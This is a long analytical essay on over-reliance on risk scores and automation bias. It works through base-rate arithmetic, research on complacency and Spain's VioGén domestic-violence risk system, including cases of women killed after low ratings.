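# Over-reliance on AI risk assessments and the false sense of security it can create

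## What a risk score tells its reader, and what over-reliance means

Risk assessment systems estimate how likely a harm is in a given case. Police forces use them to decide which victims of domestic violence need protection (as with Spain's VioGén), and judges consult them when deciding whom to release before trial. Hospitals use them to spot patients in danger, banks to estimate possible losses, and computer security teams to sort more alerts than anyone could read. Some are questionnaires with points that can be added up by hand. Others are machine-learning models, including language models that write an opinion in prose. A "risk assessment output" is any score, category, alert or written judgement these systems produce about how likely a harm is.

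People can rely too heavily on these outputs. A low score, or the absence of an alert, can leave a police officer or a doctor feeling safer than the evidence allows. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) traces awareness of the problem to the aviation industry of the late 1980s, and lists clinical diagnosis, forensic science, credit scoring and hiring among the fields where it now occurs. People also ignore outputs that are right, which causes harm too. Telling these two faults apart is hard, and it depends on what the output means.

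### From inputs to a category

A designer first chooses the inputs, such as questionnaire answers, laboratory values, past arrests or log entries. The system then combines them, usually into a number. In a points scheme, experts or statisticians fix a weight for each answer, and the score is the sum. In a learned model, an algorithm adjusts the weights, sometimes millions of them, until the results fit past cases with recorded outcomes. Somebody sets a threshold on the number, and the user sees a word such as "high" or "low", or sees nothing because the case fell below the threshold.

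The choice of threshold depends on workload and cost as much as on danger. With a lower threshold, the system flags more cases, so it misses fewer harms but raises more false alarms. An agency with enough staff to visit 1,000 households may set the threshold so that 1,000 households score above it. "Low risk" then means roughly that a household scored below the 1,000 the agency had time to visit, but most readers probably don't understand it that way.

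Even with a sensible threshold, the label describes a group of similar cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two hypothetical loan applications with identical entries. The AI rates both applicants unlikely to default, but one of them does. Because the inputs were the same, no adjustment of the model's weights could have separated the two. A system is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives 1,000 cases a risk of 0.4%, about four of them should end in harm. Those four are consistent with a system that is working properly, and a "low" rating doesn't show which cases they will be.

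### Ten thousand cases

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 cases end in harm. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that end in harm regardless of score, is 1%. The system flags 1,000 cases, and 60 of them end in harm. The 9,000 cases it does not flag are the cleared cases. Of these, 40 end in harm, and they are called misses, or false negatives.

| | Flagged | Cleared | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
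| Harm occurs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No harm occurs | 940 | 8,960 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Share ending in harm | 6% | 0.44% | 1% |

Suppose the head of the agency hears that 99.6% of cleared cases are safe. This is true but not very informative, because 99% of all cases were safe anyway. If the agency had cleared 9,000 cases at random, there would have been about 90 harms among them. The system reduced that to 40, which is a worthwhile gain, but it is hard to see in the difference between 99% and 99.6%. It is also hard to see from those percentages that 40 of every 100 harms happen in cases the system cleared.

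Overall accuracy, the share of cases that a system classifies correctly, is a worse guide. Here the system is right about 60 harms and 8,960 harmless cases, so its accuracy is 90.2%. A system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, but it would miss all 100 harms instead of 40. When harm is rare, any figure averaged over all cases mostly reflects the harmless ones. Two more useful measures are the share of harms the system catches (60%, which machine-learning researchers call its recall) and the risk among cleared cases compared with the base rate (0.44% against 1%). By those measures the system does separate higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones, and a flagged case is 13.5 times as likely to end in harm as a cleared one, but it doesn't separate them well enough for anyone to treat "cleared" as "safe" where a single miss might mean a death.

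### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means acting on an output when it is wrong, or checking it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, usually an unintended one, whereas trust is an attitude. A nurse may distrust a score and still follow it because doing so saves time on a busy ward, so a survey of her trust in the system would not measure how much she relies on it.

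Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues formally defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions. It can lead people to make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not report it, or commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it.

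*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates omission errors with driver-assistance systems. In the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The paper also describes the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system that used no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Users accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, which looks like commission error on an institutional scale.

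Complacency is a related fault that sets in earlier, when people monitor a system less because it has usually been right. An analyst who stops looking at the raw log because the alerts have been good for months is complacent even before any decision goes wrong.

When a system clears a case, the reader's errors are mostly omissions, because nothing prompts the reader to act. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical AI, describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. The effect is "reportedly strongest" when the machine advises that a case is normal. This would matter a great deal for cleared cases if it holds generally, but the paper repeats the claim from an earlier source and does not test it.

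### Attention and neglected base rates

The most influential explanation of why people over-rely on automation, even when they know better, comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), which reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias together. Researchers had usually treated complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a failure of judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It is usually reasonable to give less attention to a task that seems to run itself. On this account, a person can make a commission error with the contrary evidence in plain view because they gave it too little attention for it to affect their decision.

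The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it. An account based on attention can explain these findings, since knowing that a system can err does not give people more attention for checking it.

Later evidence on the role of workload is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites research that found automation bias in people with only one task, and suggests that the difficulty of verifying an output may itself be a cause. The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. The central idea probably still holds, because someone with a single task can still save effort on a tedious check, but a lighter workload alone may not solve the problem.

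Mikhaylova and colleagues offer a different explanation, which concerns reasoning. They propose to treat over-reliance as a case of base-rate neglect, an error that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first described. In one of Kahneman's illustrations, a recruiter reads an impressive résumé and predicts that the candidate will stay in a management job for three years, without asking how many managers in that field stay so long. A user of an AI system may do the same thing, taking the output as the whole answer when it is one piece of evidence that should shift a prior probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

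P(harm | flagged) = recall × P(harm) / [recall × P(harm) + false-positive rate × P(no harm)]

In the invented example, the recall is 60%, the false-positive rate is about 9.5% (940 out of 9,900) and P(harm) is 1%, which gives the 6% in the table. Someone who ignored the base rate, and so tacitly assumed that harm and no harm were equally likely beforehand, would get 86%.

So the proposal explains well why people overreact to flags, but it explains false reassurance less well. The same fifty-fifty mistake about a *cleared* case gives a 31% chance of harm, far above the true 0.44%, which should make people more worried. If neglect of base rates makes them feel too safe, it must work in some other way. They may credit the system with safety that comes from the low base rate, as with the 99.6% above. Or they may ignore what they know from outside the system. Suppose a caseworker has learned something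 that the questionnaire does not ask about, and that this fact alone puts the chance of harm at 10%. If the system's error rates are the same for such cases as for others, a low rating should lower her estimate to about 4.7%. If she instead uses the 0.44% for cleared cases in general, she will underestimate the danger about tenfold.

Mikhaylova and colleagues mean to cover that second situation, since they count ignoring clues the system can't access as part of over-reliance. But their workshop paper proposes an interface for testing the idea, so the explanation is best treated as a hypothesis.

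### When following the system is justified

Following an output that turns out to be wrong is not always a mistake. Fok and Weld imagine a task in which the human is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An uncertain human is right to defer to the AI, even on the one occasion in 100,000 when it errs. They call reliance outcome-graded when researchers judge it by whether the advice proved correct, and strategy-graded when researchers judge it by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. They prefer the strategy-graded standard because nobody can know the outcome when deciding. Experimenters still often grade by outcome, because they know the right answers and can count how often people accepted wrong advice. That count is useful for measuring harm, but it can be an unfair way to judge the people involved.

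Fok and Weld's rule, to rely on whoever is most likely to be correct, needs adjusting for rare harms. Taken literally, it would favour the system that never flags anything, which is 99% accurate, over the one that catches 60 harms. The comparison has to weigh the consequences of errors. If a caseworker would find only 40 of the 100 harms by picking 1,000 cases herself, she does better to follow the system that finds 60, even though it misses the rest.

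Whether she should also take a second look at cleared cases depends on the stakes. One cleared case in 225 ends in harm, so if a second look takes ten minutes and never fails, finding each miss takes about 37 hours of work. Few people would do that much work to recover a library book, but it is a small effort to prevent a killing. An agency that declined to make that effort when lives were at stake would be over-relying on the score, even in years when no harm occurred.

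A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether people rely too much on a tool. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with three yes-or-no recommendations, two right and one wrong, and a person who follows two of them. Her acceptance rate is 66.7% whichever one she rejects, but her accuracy is 100% if she rejects the wrong recommendation and 33.3% if she follows it and rejects a right one.

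A higher score for using AI advice correctly doesn't always mean that people have become better at judging it. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. The share of trials on which participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest interface to 66.9% with the richest. The score rose only because participants were more willing to follow the AI; they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75%.

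Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate willingness to follow from the ability to discriminate. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr[a = y(AI) | y(AI) ≠ y(H)]

where *a* is the final decision, y(AI) the system's recommendation and y(H) the person's own judgement before seeing it. Only disagreements count, because a person who would have decided the same way unaided has not relied on anything. Over-reliance is then a γ above that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and under-reliance a γ below it. Someone with exactly the right γ can still lose by following on the wrong occasions, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Both kinds of loss are measured in payoffs, so that an error counts for more when more depends on it.

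Measuring over-reliance this way requires knowing the person's unaided judgement. Experimenters can collect it, but a police station or hospital ward usually records only the final decision. Experimenters have not settled on a method either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found the measures still fragmented. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the rates they report may not apply to professionals.

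The opposite fault is ignoring good advice, which researchers call under-reliance or disuse. They use "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to avoid a system or reject its accurate recommendations. One source of under-reliance is overconfidence. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants who overrated their own competence relied less on the AI than others did. Under-reliance can also be more common than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started with the right answer. The second figure rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. A warning against over-reliance can easily do more harm than good if it makes people disregard sound alerts.

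### Why misses are harder to learn from than false alarms

Staff open flagged cases, so they often find out soon if nothing is wrong, and they complain about the wasted visit. In the invented example, this happens up to 940 times. Nobody investigates a cleared case until harm occurs, and even then someone has to connect the harm with the earlier rating. The people who relied on the score never learn about a fraud that no one detects, or a patient who falls ill again and goes to a different hospital.

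Daily experience therefore builds confidence in the system whether or not it is warranted. A worker who handles 100 cleared cases in a year has roughly a 64% chance of seeing no misses. Her clearances will seem to have been right, although 99 in 100 cases would have ended safely with no system at all. This can encourage complacency. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. The paper also describes a usually reliable model that is applied to a patient unlike those in its training data and still predicts, with confidence, a low risk of malignancy. A busy clinician may have no reason to question that prediction.

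The imbalance can also affect where the threshold is set. Managers hear about false alarms every week but rarely about misses, so they probably feel more pressure to flag fewer cases, which produces more misses.

Feedback on flagged cases is also incomplete. If the police protect a woman whom the system rated high risk and no attack follows, they cannot tell whether the rating was a false alarm or the protection worked. But someone has at least looked at her case. To find misses before anyone is harmed, an organisation has to review cleared cases that give it no reason for concern, and at a rate of one miss in 225, it has to review a great many.

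## Spain's police risk score for domestic violence

Spanish police have used VioGén since July 2007 to estimate how likely a man who has attacked his partner or former partner is to attack her again. The Basque Country and Catalonia have their own tools. Elsewhere in Spain, the police protection a woman gets depends largely on the risk level VioGén assigns. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, counted 106,992 active cases at the end of October 2026, with 89,541 of them at the lowest level. With so many cases at that level, even a tiny share of wrong ratings means that some women die after the police have rated them low risk.

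### From the interview to a risk level

When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and fills in a form. Ideally the officer also reads the documents, talks to witnesses and checks what other agencies know. The form in use in 2022 had 35 questions. A New York Times investigation, which The Star republished in 2024, lists some of them, such as whether the aggression had escalated in the last six months, whether the man abused drugs or alcohol, and whether the woman had told him she wanted to leave.

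The answers go into a classical statistical model that doesn't use machine learning. According to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, each risk factor that is present adds a preset number of points, and the total falls into one of five bands. For a version of the form called VPR4.0, the developers selected 3,907 women who had reported violence in the autumn of 2015 and followed their cases until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60% of the sample and tested it on the rest. They also doubled the weights of most of the thirteen factors they regarded as warning signs of homicide, including death threats, extreme jealousy and the woman's own fear that the man might kill her. The highest possible total was about 77 points.

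The bands for VPR4.0 were as follows, with the intervals for routine reassessment under a 2019 protocol. Most of these figures come from Eticas, but the 90-day interval for the lowest level comes from a poster by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues.

| Level | Points (VPR4.0) | Routine reassessment within | Share of active cases, 2021 | Active cases, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 to 9.4 | 90 days | 45.3% | level abolished |
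| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 60 days | 41.8% | 89,541 (83.7%) |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 30 days | 12.0% | 16,405 (15.3%) |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 7 days | 0.8% | 1,026 (1.0%) |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 72 hours | 0.02% | 20 (0.02%) |

When the developers drew these bands, they wanted few false negatives at the bottom threshold and most of the serious cases in the upper levels, but they also wanted the distribution of cases to be proportionate to the resources available for protection. A "low" score therefore partly reflects how many women the police had the resources to protect at the time. Eticas claims that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as its budget allows. That seems to overstate the evidence, since a budget cut doesn't change anyone's risk level until somebody redraws the bands.

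Since 2019 the software has also calculated the risk of homicide separately, and it uses the result to mark some cases as "special relevance" regardless of their general risk level. In these cases, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), VioGén automatically adds a notice to the police report recommending that the judge and prosecutor obtain a further assessment from forensic experts.

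The officer then confirms the level or changes it. Under the 2019 protocol, officers could raise the level but not lower it, so their review could only increase protection, as a safeguard against underestimated risk. The ministry's handbook, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), describes the rating as a probabilistic estimate for a particular time and context, meant to help a professional decide.

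The protection a woman receives depends on her final risk level. A woman at the negligible level received the same police measures as anyone who reports a crime, plus a review every three months and further protection if necessary, according to the Delegación del Gobierno contra la Violencia de Género's *Atención policial*. Women with low scores mostly got follow-up calls. At higher levels, police patrolled near the woman's home and monitored the man's movements, and she had access to a shelter. At the extreme level, she had police protection around the clock.

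The Interior Ministry announced a renewed system, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set out its new protocol. In El País's *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026), officials describe a faster system that is open to more institutions. VioGén 2 dropped the "negligible" risk level, and the ministry's statistics for October 2025 list only the other four. Removing that label was sensible, since it told women who had just reported an attack that their risk was negligible. But the change did little to move women into the levels that bring real protection. The two lowest levels held 87% of active cases in 2021, and the single lowest level held 84% in October 2026. The overhaul of the risk factors themselves was still to come.

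### Lobna Hemid and Stefany González Escarraman

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack in a flat outside Madrid and beat her with a piece of it. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer clicked through VioGén's 35 questions, and the system rated her risk as "low". The police accepted the rating, and Hemid went home with no further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself. She was 32 and had four children.

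In those seven weeks, the score influenced people who had not helped produce it. Hemid obtained a restraining order a few days after the attack, so the court evidently saw some danger. Her husband moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her publicly assigned lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". An estimate from one night's interview had become a reason not to act on later threats, although those threats were new information that called for a fresh estimate.

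It is hard to say where the assessment went wrong because the police have not released it. A separate police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams and staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble told the reporters that no officer had interviewed them. The fault may lie in the answers, the weights given to them or the officer's decision to accept the total, and each would need a different remedy.

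In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old living near Seville, went to the police after her husband punched and choked her. The police interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. A judge refused, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal history. About a month later, he stabbed her to death with their children present. Her family sued, and in 2020 a court held the state responsible for assessing her risk badly and not protecting her enough.

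The court should have been a second check on the police assessment. The score came largely from what Escarraman had told the police the day before, and the judge could have asked her about it in person. Treating the score as separate evidence meant counting her answers twice and repeating anything the interview had missed.

María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, treats the VioGén score as one element among several, according to the BBC's 2025 article *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. She sometimes grants protection orders to women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger where the rating is medium or high. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no systematic studies of how the score influences Spanish courts or police, whereas researchers have studied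 American courts closely.

Proving that a higher rating would have saved someone is even harder. Magro Servet's (2021) legal commentary on a ruling that held the Spanish state liable for an inadequate risk assessment includes the point that nobody can be sure a high rating would have prevented the crime. The same uncertainty applies to the BBC's main case. A woman named Lina had been rated medium risk, a level that brings some follow-up, when she died in a fire at her home in Benalmádena in February 2025. The police arrested her former partner, whom her son reportedly blamed for the killing.

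All three women died before their next routine check was due. Lina had reported her former partner three weeks earlier, and the interval at medium risk was 30 days. Hemid died about 50 days into a 60-day interval, and Escarraman one month into a three-month interval. Journalists chose these cases because they ended badly, so the cases don't show how often women die between checks. Because the current score determines when the next check is due, the women whose risk the system has most underestimated wait longest for a correction, unless someone reports a new incident first.

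### How often officers change the rating

Officials told the Times that officers accept VioGén's score about 95% of the time. Both Eticas and the BBC trace that figure to a 2014 study, done before the VPR4.0 form, the homicide scale or VioGén 2 existed. Eticas treats the other 5% as cases where officers raised the score, and concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight.

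The acceptance rate can't support that conclusion without the error rate. According to the ministry's own figures, about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk have reported further harm. If 83% of cases sit at those two levels, the score missed between about 7% and 12% of all cases, even after officers raised some ratings. Officers with perfect foresight would therefore have raised many more than one rating in twenty.

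Real officers don't have perfect foresight. To judge their reviews, one would need to compare how often they raised the ratings of women who later came to harm with how often they raised the ratings of women who did not. When the Times investigated, the ministry had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness, so outsiders could not make this comparison.

Workload may affect how much officers rely on the automatic rating. Eticas cites research from 2020 in which officers relied on it more when the pandemic added to their work. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention would predict this, but the finding doesn't show whether officers were wrong to accept the rating in the additional cases.

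Calling a 14% risk "low" can also be misleading, because most people would not consider a one-in-seven chance of further violence low. The ministry's figure for all cases is very close, at about 15%. The ministry may have counted the two differently, but if they are comparable, a low rating meant roughly average risk.

### What the ratings of the women who died show

Between 2007 and the Times report, partners or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. VioGén had assessed 247 of them. The rest had no score because nobody had reported the violence against them to the police. The ministry declined to disclose the ratings of the 247, so the Times used reports that a Spanish judicial agency had issued almost every year from 2010 to 2022. These gave the ratings of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

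The 56% figure is less damning than it sounds because most women in VioGén have such ratings. The Times put their share of cases at 83% in 2024. If the levels had nothing to do with the risk of being killed, these women would account for about the same share of deaths, so the score probably does carry information about who is in mortal danger. On these numbers, a woman at medium risk or above was nearly four times as likely to die as a woman at the lower levels.

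Most of the deaths, however, come from earlier years, when an even larger share of cases was rated at the low levels. Eticas puts that share at 94% in 2015, falling to 87% by 2021. With those shares, the ratio rises to between five and thirteen. Police protection also makes the score look less accurate than it is, since patrols and shelters presumably prevented some killings at the higher levels.

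Other problems bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The shares of cases at each risk level are snapshots of the files open on a given day, and women don't stay at the top levels for long. VioGén rates nine or ten women a month as extreme risk in Málaga alone, according to the BBC, yet all of Spain had only 20 open extreme cases at the end of October 2026. Many women now at low risk must have started at a higher level. If the judicial reports recorded the first rating of the women who died, comparing those ratings with a snapshot makes the system look better than it is. The ministry also says that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. The 98 cases are only two-fifths of the 247 and may not be typical.

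So I would not put much weight on any particular ratio. But even after all these adjustments, the score was better than chance at identifying women in mortal danger, at least on the most natural reading of the figures, and more than half of the reviewed deaths were among cleared cases.

### The ministry's defence

The Interior Ministry's main argument is that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. The 247 deaths are about 0.03% of the 814,000 victims who had reported violence since 2007. The developers added a homicide scale in 2019. In their own validation, which Eticas quotes, it caught 84% of killings and correctly cleared 60% of the other cases. They also reported that 19% of the cases it flagged were killings. Given the other two figures, this is only possible if about one in ten cases in the sample was a killing, a far higher share than among all victims who had reported violence.

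At the real rate of 247 killings among 814,000 women, a scale with the same error rates would flag about 326,000 women to catch 207 of the killings, and would miss the other 40. Only about one in 1,600 flagged women would be killed, and the police could not guard 326,000 women around the clock. In October 2026, only 13% of active cases carried the special-relevance mark, so the cut-off in daily use may be stricter than in the validation study. If so, it probably misses more killings.

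The ministry is right that a questionnaire can't be expected to identify the killings in advance. But most of the apparent safety of a low score comes from how rare killings are, so a family with specific reasons for fear, such as a violent man who has moved in 500 metres away, should take little comfort from the score.

The ministry also argues that VioGén works. Repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, told the Times that there would be more violence and more homicides without it. In El País, the official in charge of VioGén points to a fall of more than 20% in killings since Spain began keeping statistics on them.

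These may well be real achievements, but it is hard to know how much VioGén contributed. Spain changed its laws, courts and policing of domestic violence over the same period. If women also began to report milder violence, the share of repeat attacks could have fallen with no improvement in protection. Researchers can't test this with a control group, because they would have to leave some women unassessed on purpose. The figures also cover the whole programme, including patrols and shelters, and a woman with a low score never receives most of these measures. The figures are a good reason to keep the programme, but they don't show whether her score was right.

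I think a better argument for the score is what it replaced. Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who worked on VioGén, told the Times that investigations used to depend on the experience of the individual policeman. A young officer on a night shift may well judge risk worse alone than with 35 questions and a weighted sum. The BBC reports that even critics agree a standard response makes sense. The case for using the score is therefore fairly strong, and police could use it while checking low scores much more carefully than they checked Hemid's.

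### An audit without the data

In 2018 Eticas began asking the ministry for information, and it later offered to audit VioGén confidentially and free of charge. The ministry never accepted. Eticas then did an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence. Eticas interviewed 31 women whose cases had gone through VioGén, surveyed seven lawyers, and analysed public court records on 126 women who had reported violence and whose partners or former partners killed them between 2009 and 2019.

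Over 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock straight after an attack, and some found the questions ambiguous. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third had never learned their risk level. The Star's report describes a woman from a southern village, who gave her name as Luz. She repeatedly received low ratings because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the whole story to officers, some of whom she knew. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme, and she received round-the-clock protection. She had presumably been in serious danger for some time, but her earlier ratings were based only on what she had felt able to tell the police.

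The interviews are a small sample from a support network, and Eticas says the results don't generalise. Its statistics need more caution. Eticas found that 71 of the 126 women (56%) had no protection order and called these cases false negatives. The 55 low ratings among 98 deaths also come to 56%, but this is a coincidence, as the two figures measure different things. Judges grant protection orders and can do so for women with low scores, as Hemid's case and Judge Gutiérrez's practice both show, so the 71 cases reflect the courts as well as the police.

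The same problem affects the audit's claim that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children. Eticas had no access to the women's scores. In the records, 6 of 21 women without children had a protection order, compared with 48 of 100 women with children. With only 21 women in the smaller group, that difference could be due to chance.

López Ossorio dismissed the audit because it did not use VioGén's data, asking the BBC, "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" His objection to the numbers is fair, but odd coming from a ministry that controls the data. He worries that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system and compromise its procedures. Those risks seem manageable, since Eticas had offered to work confidentially. Until someone independent compares the scores with the outcomes, most of the evidence that VioGén predicts well will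 come from people who built it or work with the ministry.

### Too few officers

The number of active cases doubled from about 52,000 in 2015 to 107,000 in October 2026. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. A commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive there every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. According to Eticas, 27,000 officers helped monitor cases in 2021, but only 2,000 of them specialised in gender violence.

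By a rough calculation, an officer with 100 women, spread across the risk levels as in October 2026, would have to do about 14 routine reassessments a week under the 2019 intervals, or nearly three every working day, in addition to handling new complaints, court hearings and emergencies. That workload gives the officer good reason to concentrate on the women at medium risk and above, as the designers intended. The 84 women at low risk then get the least attention from the only person who could notice a wrong rating.

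The forensic experts are short of time too. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist, although a specialist prosecutor called VioGén 2 a "good" tool. VioGén's automatic notices recommend further forensic assessment, and there were 14,037 special-relevance cases that month. If a victim then waits a long time for an expert, the warning may not protect her, even though the file shows that the system issued it.

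### The dispute of 2026

In January 2026 a man killed a 33-year-old woman in Alhaurín el Grande, in the province of Málaga. VioGén had rated her risk low, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). Europa Press' *La Comunidad insta al Gobierno a revisar Viogén* reported that on 9 October Madrid's regional government demanded an urgent review of the system, because four of the eight women killed in the region "in the last year" had been rated low risk. "The algorithms of the system don't work," said Miguel Ángel García Martín, the regional minister responsible for justice. He also complained that only 132 of Madrid's 12,851 active cases were rated high or extreme risk, and that the region had one protecting officer for every 100 women.

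It is unclear when the eight deaths occurred. Infobae (2026) places them in 2025, but the headline of Europa Press' *La Comunidad de Madrid llega al 25N con siete mujeres asesinadas* (2026) gives seven killings so far in 2026, three more than in all of 2025, which implies only four that year. Perhaps the regional government was counting a different twelve months.

Whatever the dates, the deaths are weaker evidence against the algorithm than García Martín suggested. All four women whom the system had assessed were rated low risk, but the other four were not in VioGén, as his colleague Ana Dávila acknowledged in Europa Press' *La Comunidad reivindica lucha contra violencia de género frente a "izquierda hipócrita"* (2026). Nationally, 84% of cases are rated low, so four women picked at random from the system would all have low ratings about half the time. If 56% of the women killed had low ratings,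 as in the judicial reports, all four would still have them about one time in ten. Four deaths are too few to distinguish a useless score from one that works as well as VioGén seems to have worked before. High and extreme cases make up about 1% of the total nationally, as they do in Madrid.

The complaint was also part of a political fight. Dávila made her remarks on 19 November while attacking Pedro Sánchez's government and what she called the "hypocritical left". A Socialist deputy replied that the regional government had cut its own prevention budget by more than half. Spain held a general election ten days later. Before the vote, *Mejoras en el sistema Viogén y más formación en violencia de género* (Menéndez, 2026) covered proposals that included improvements to VioGén. Neither side had much reason to explain base rates. The central government had been no more careful in 2024. After former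 partners killed three women within 24 hours, including one whom VioGén had rated low risk, the interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, said he still had "absolute confidence" in the system.

The ministry was by then preparing new risk factors. Officials had told El País in January 2026 that the overhaul would come that year. On 1 December Grande-Marlaska, now an acting minister, announced that the new assessment would cover attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, economic control, digital violence and harassment, threats to children or their exposure to violence, and cruelty to pets. Ministry sources called it "a new predictive model" but said it was still in development, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Two days later, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry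 had studied dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government would have to bring the protocol into force.

The most telling item on the list is strangulation, which officials described to El País as the main indicator of lethal violence where there has already been physical violence. Escarraman's husband had choked her before VioGén rated her risk negligible, and ten years later strangulation had still not been added as a separate indicator. In a weighted sum, a danger sign without its own item can raise the score only through a broader item, such as serious physical violence. An officer who recognized the danger of choking could have raised the rating by hand, but trusting the score gave officers no reason to do so.

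The ministry also says that the new model will take more account of changes in the victim's and the aggressor's circumstances. This could help in a case like Hemid's, where the threats continued after the first interview, but only if an officer who is responsible for 100 other women learns of the threats in time.

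## Experiments in which the system gives wrong advice

Records from ordinary work, like VioGén's 95% acceptance rate, rarely show whether people were right to agree with the system. Experimenters get round this by taking cases with known answers, having the system give wrong advice on some of them, and comparing people who saw that advice with people who didn't. If the people who saw the wrong advice do badly on those cases while the others do well, the advice caused the difference. The comparison group matters as much as the wrong advice, and some of the best-known experiments have a weak comparison group.

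### Two flight simulations

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine detected malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the varying one.

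Some people in the constant condition had a routine that performed consistently poorly, so predictability seems to matter as well as quality. A system whose performance keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking it. Most risk scores in daily use are of the constant kind, with the same questions and weights for years.

When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people caught the automation's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Parasuraman and Manzey later based their attention account of complacency on the contrast between this result and the result for people who had other tasks as well. A police officer responsible for 100 women clearly has other tasks besides monitoring the system.

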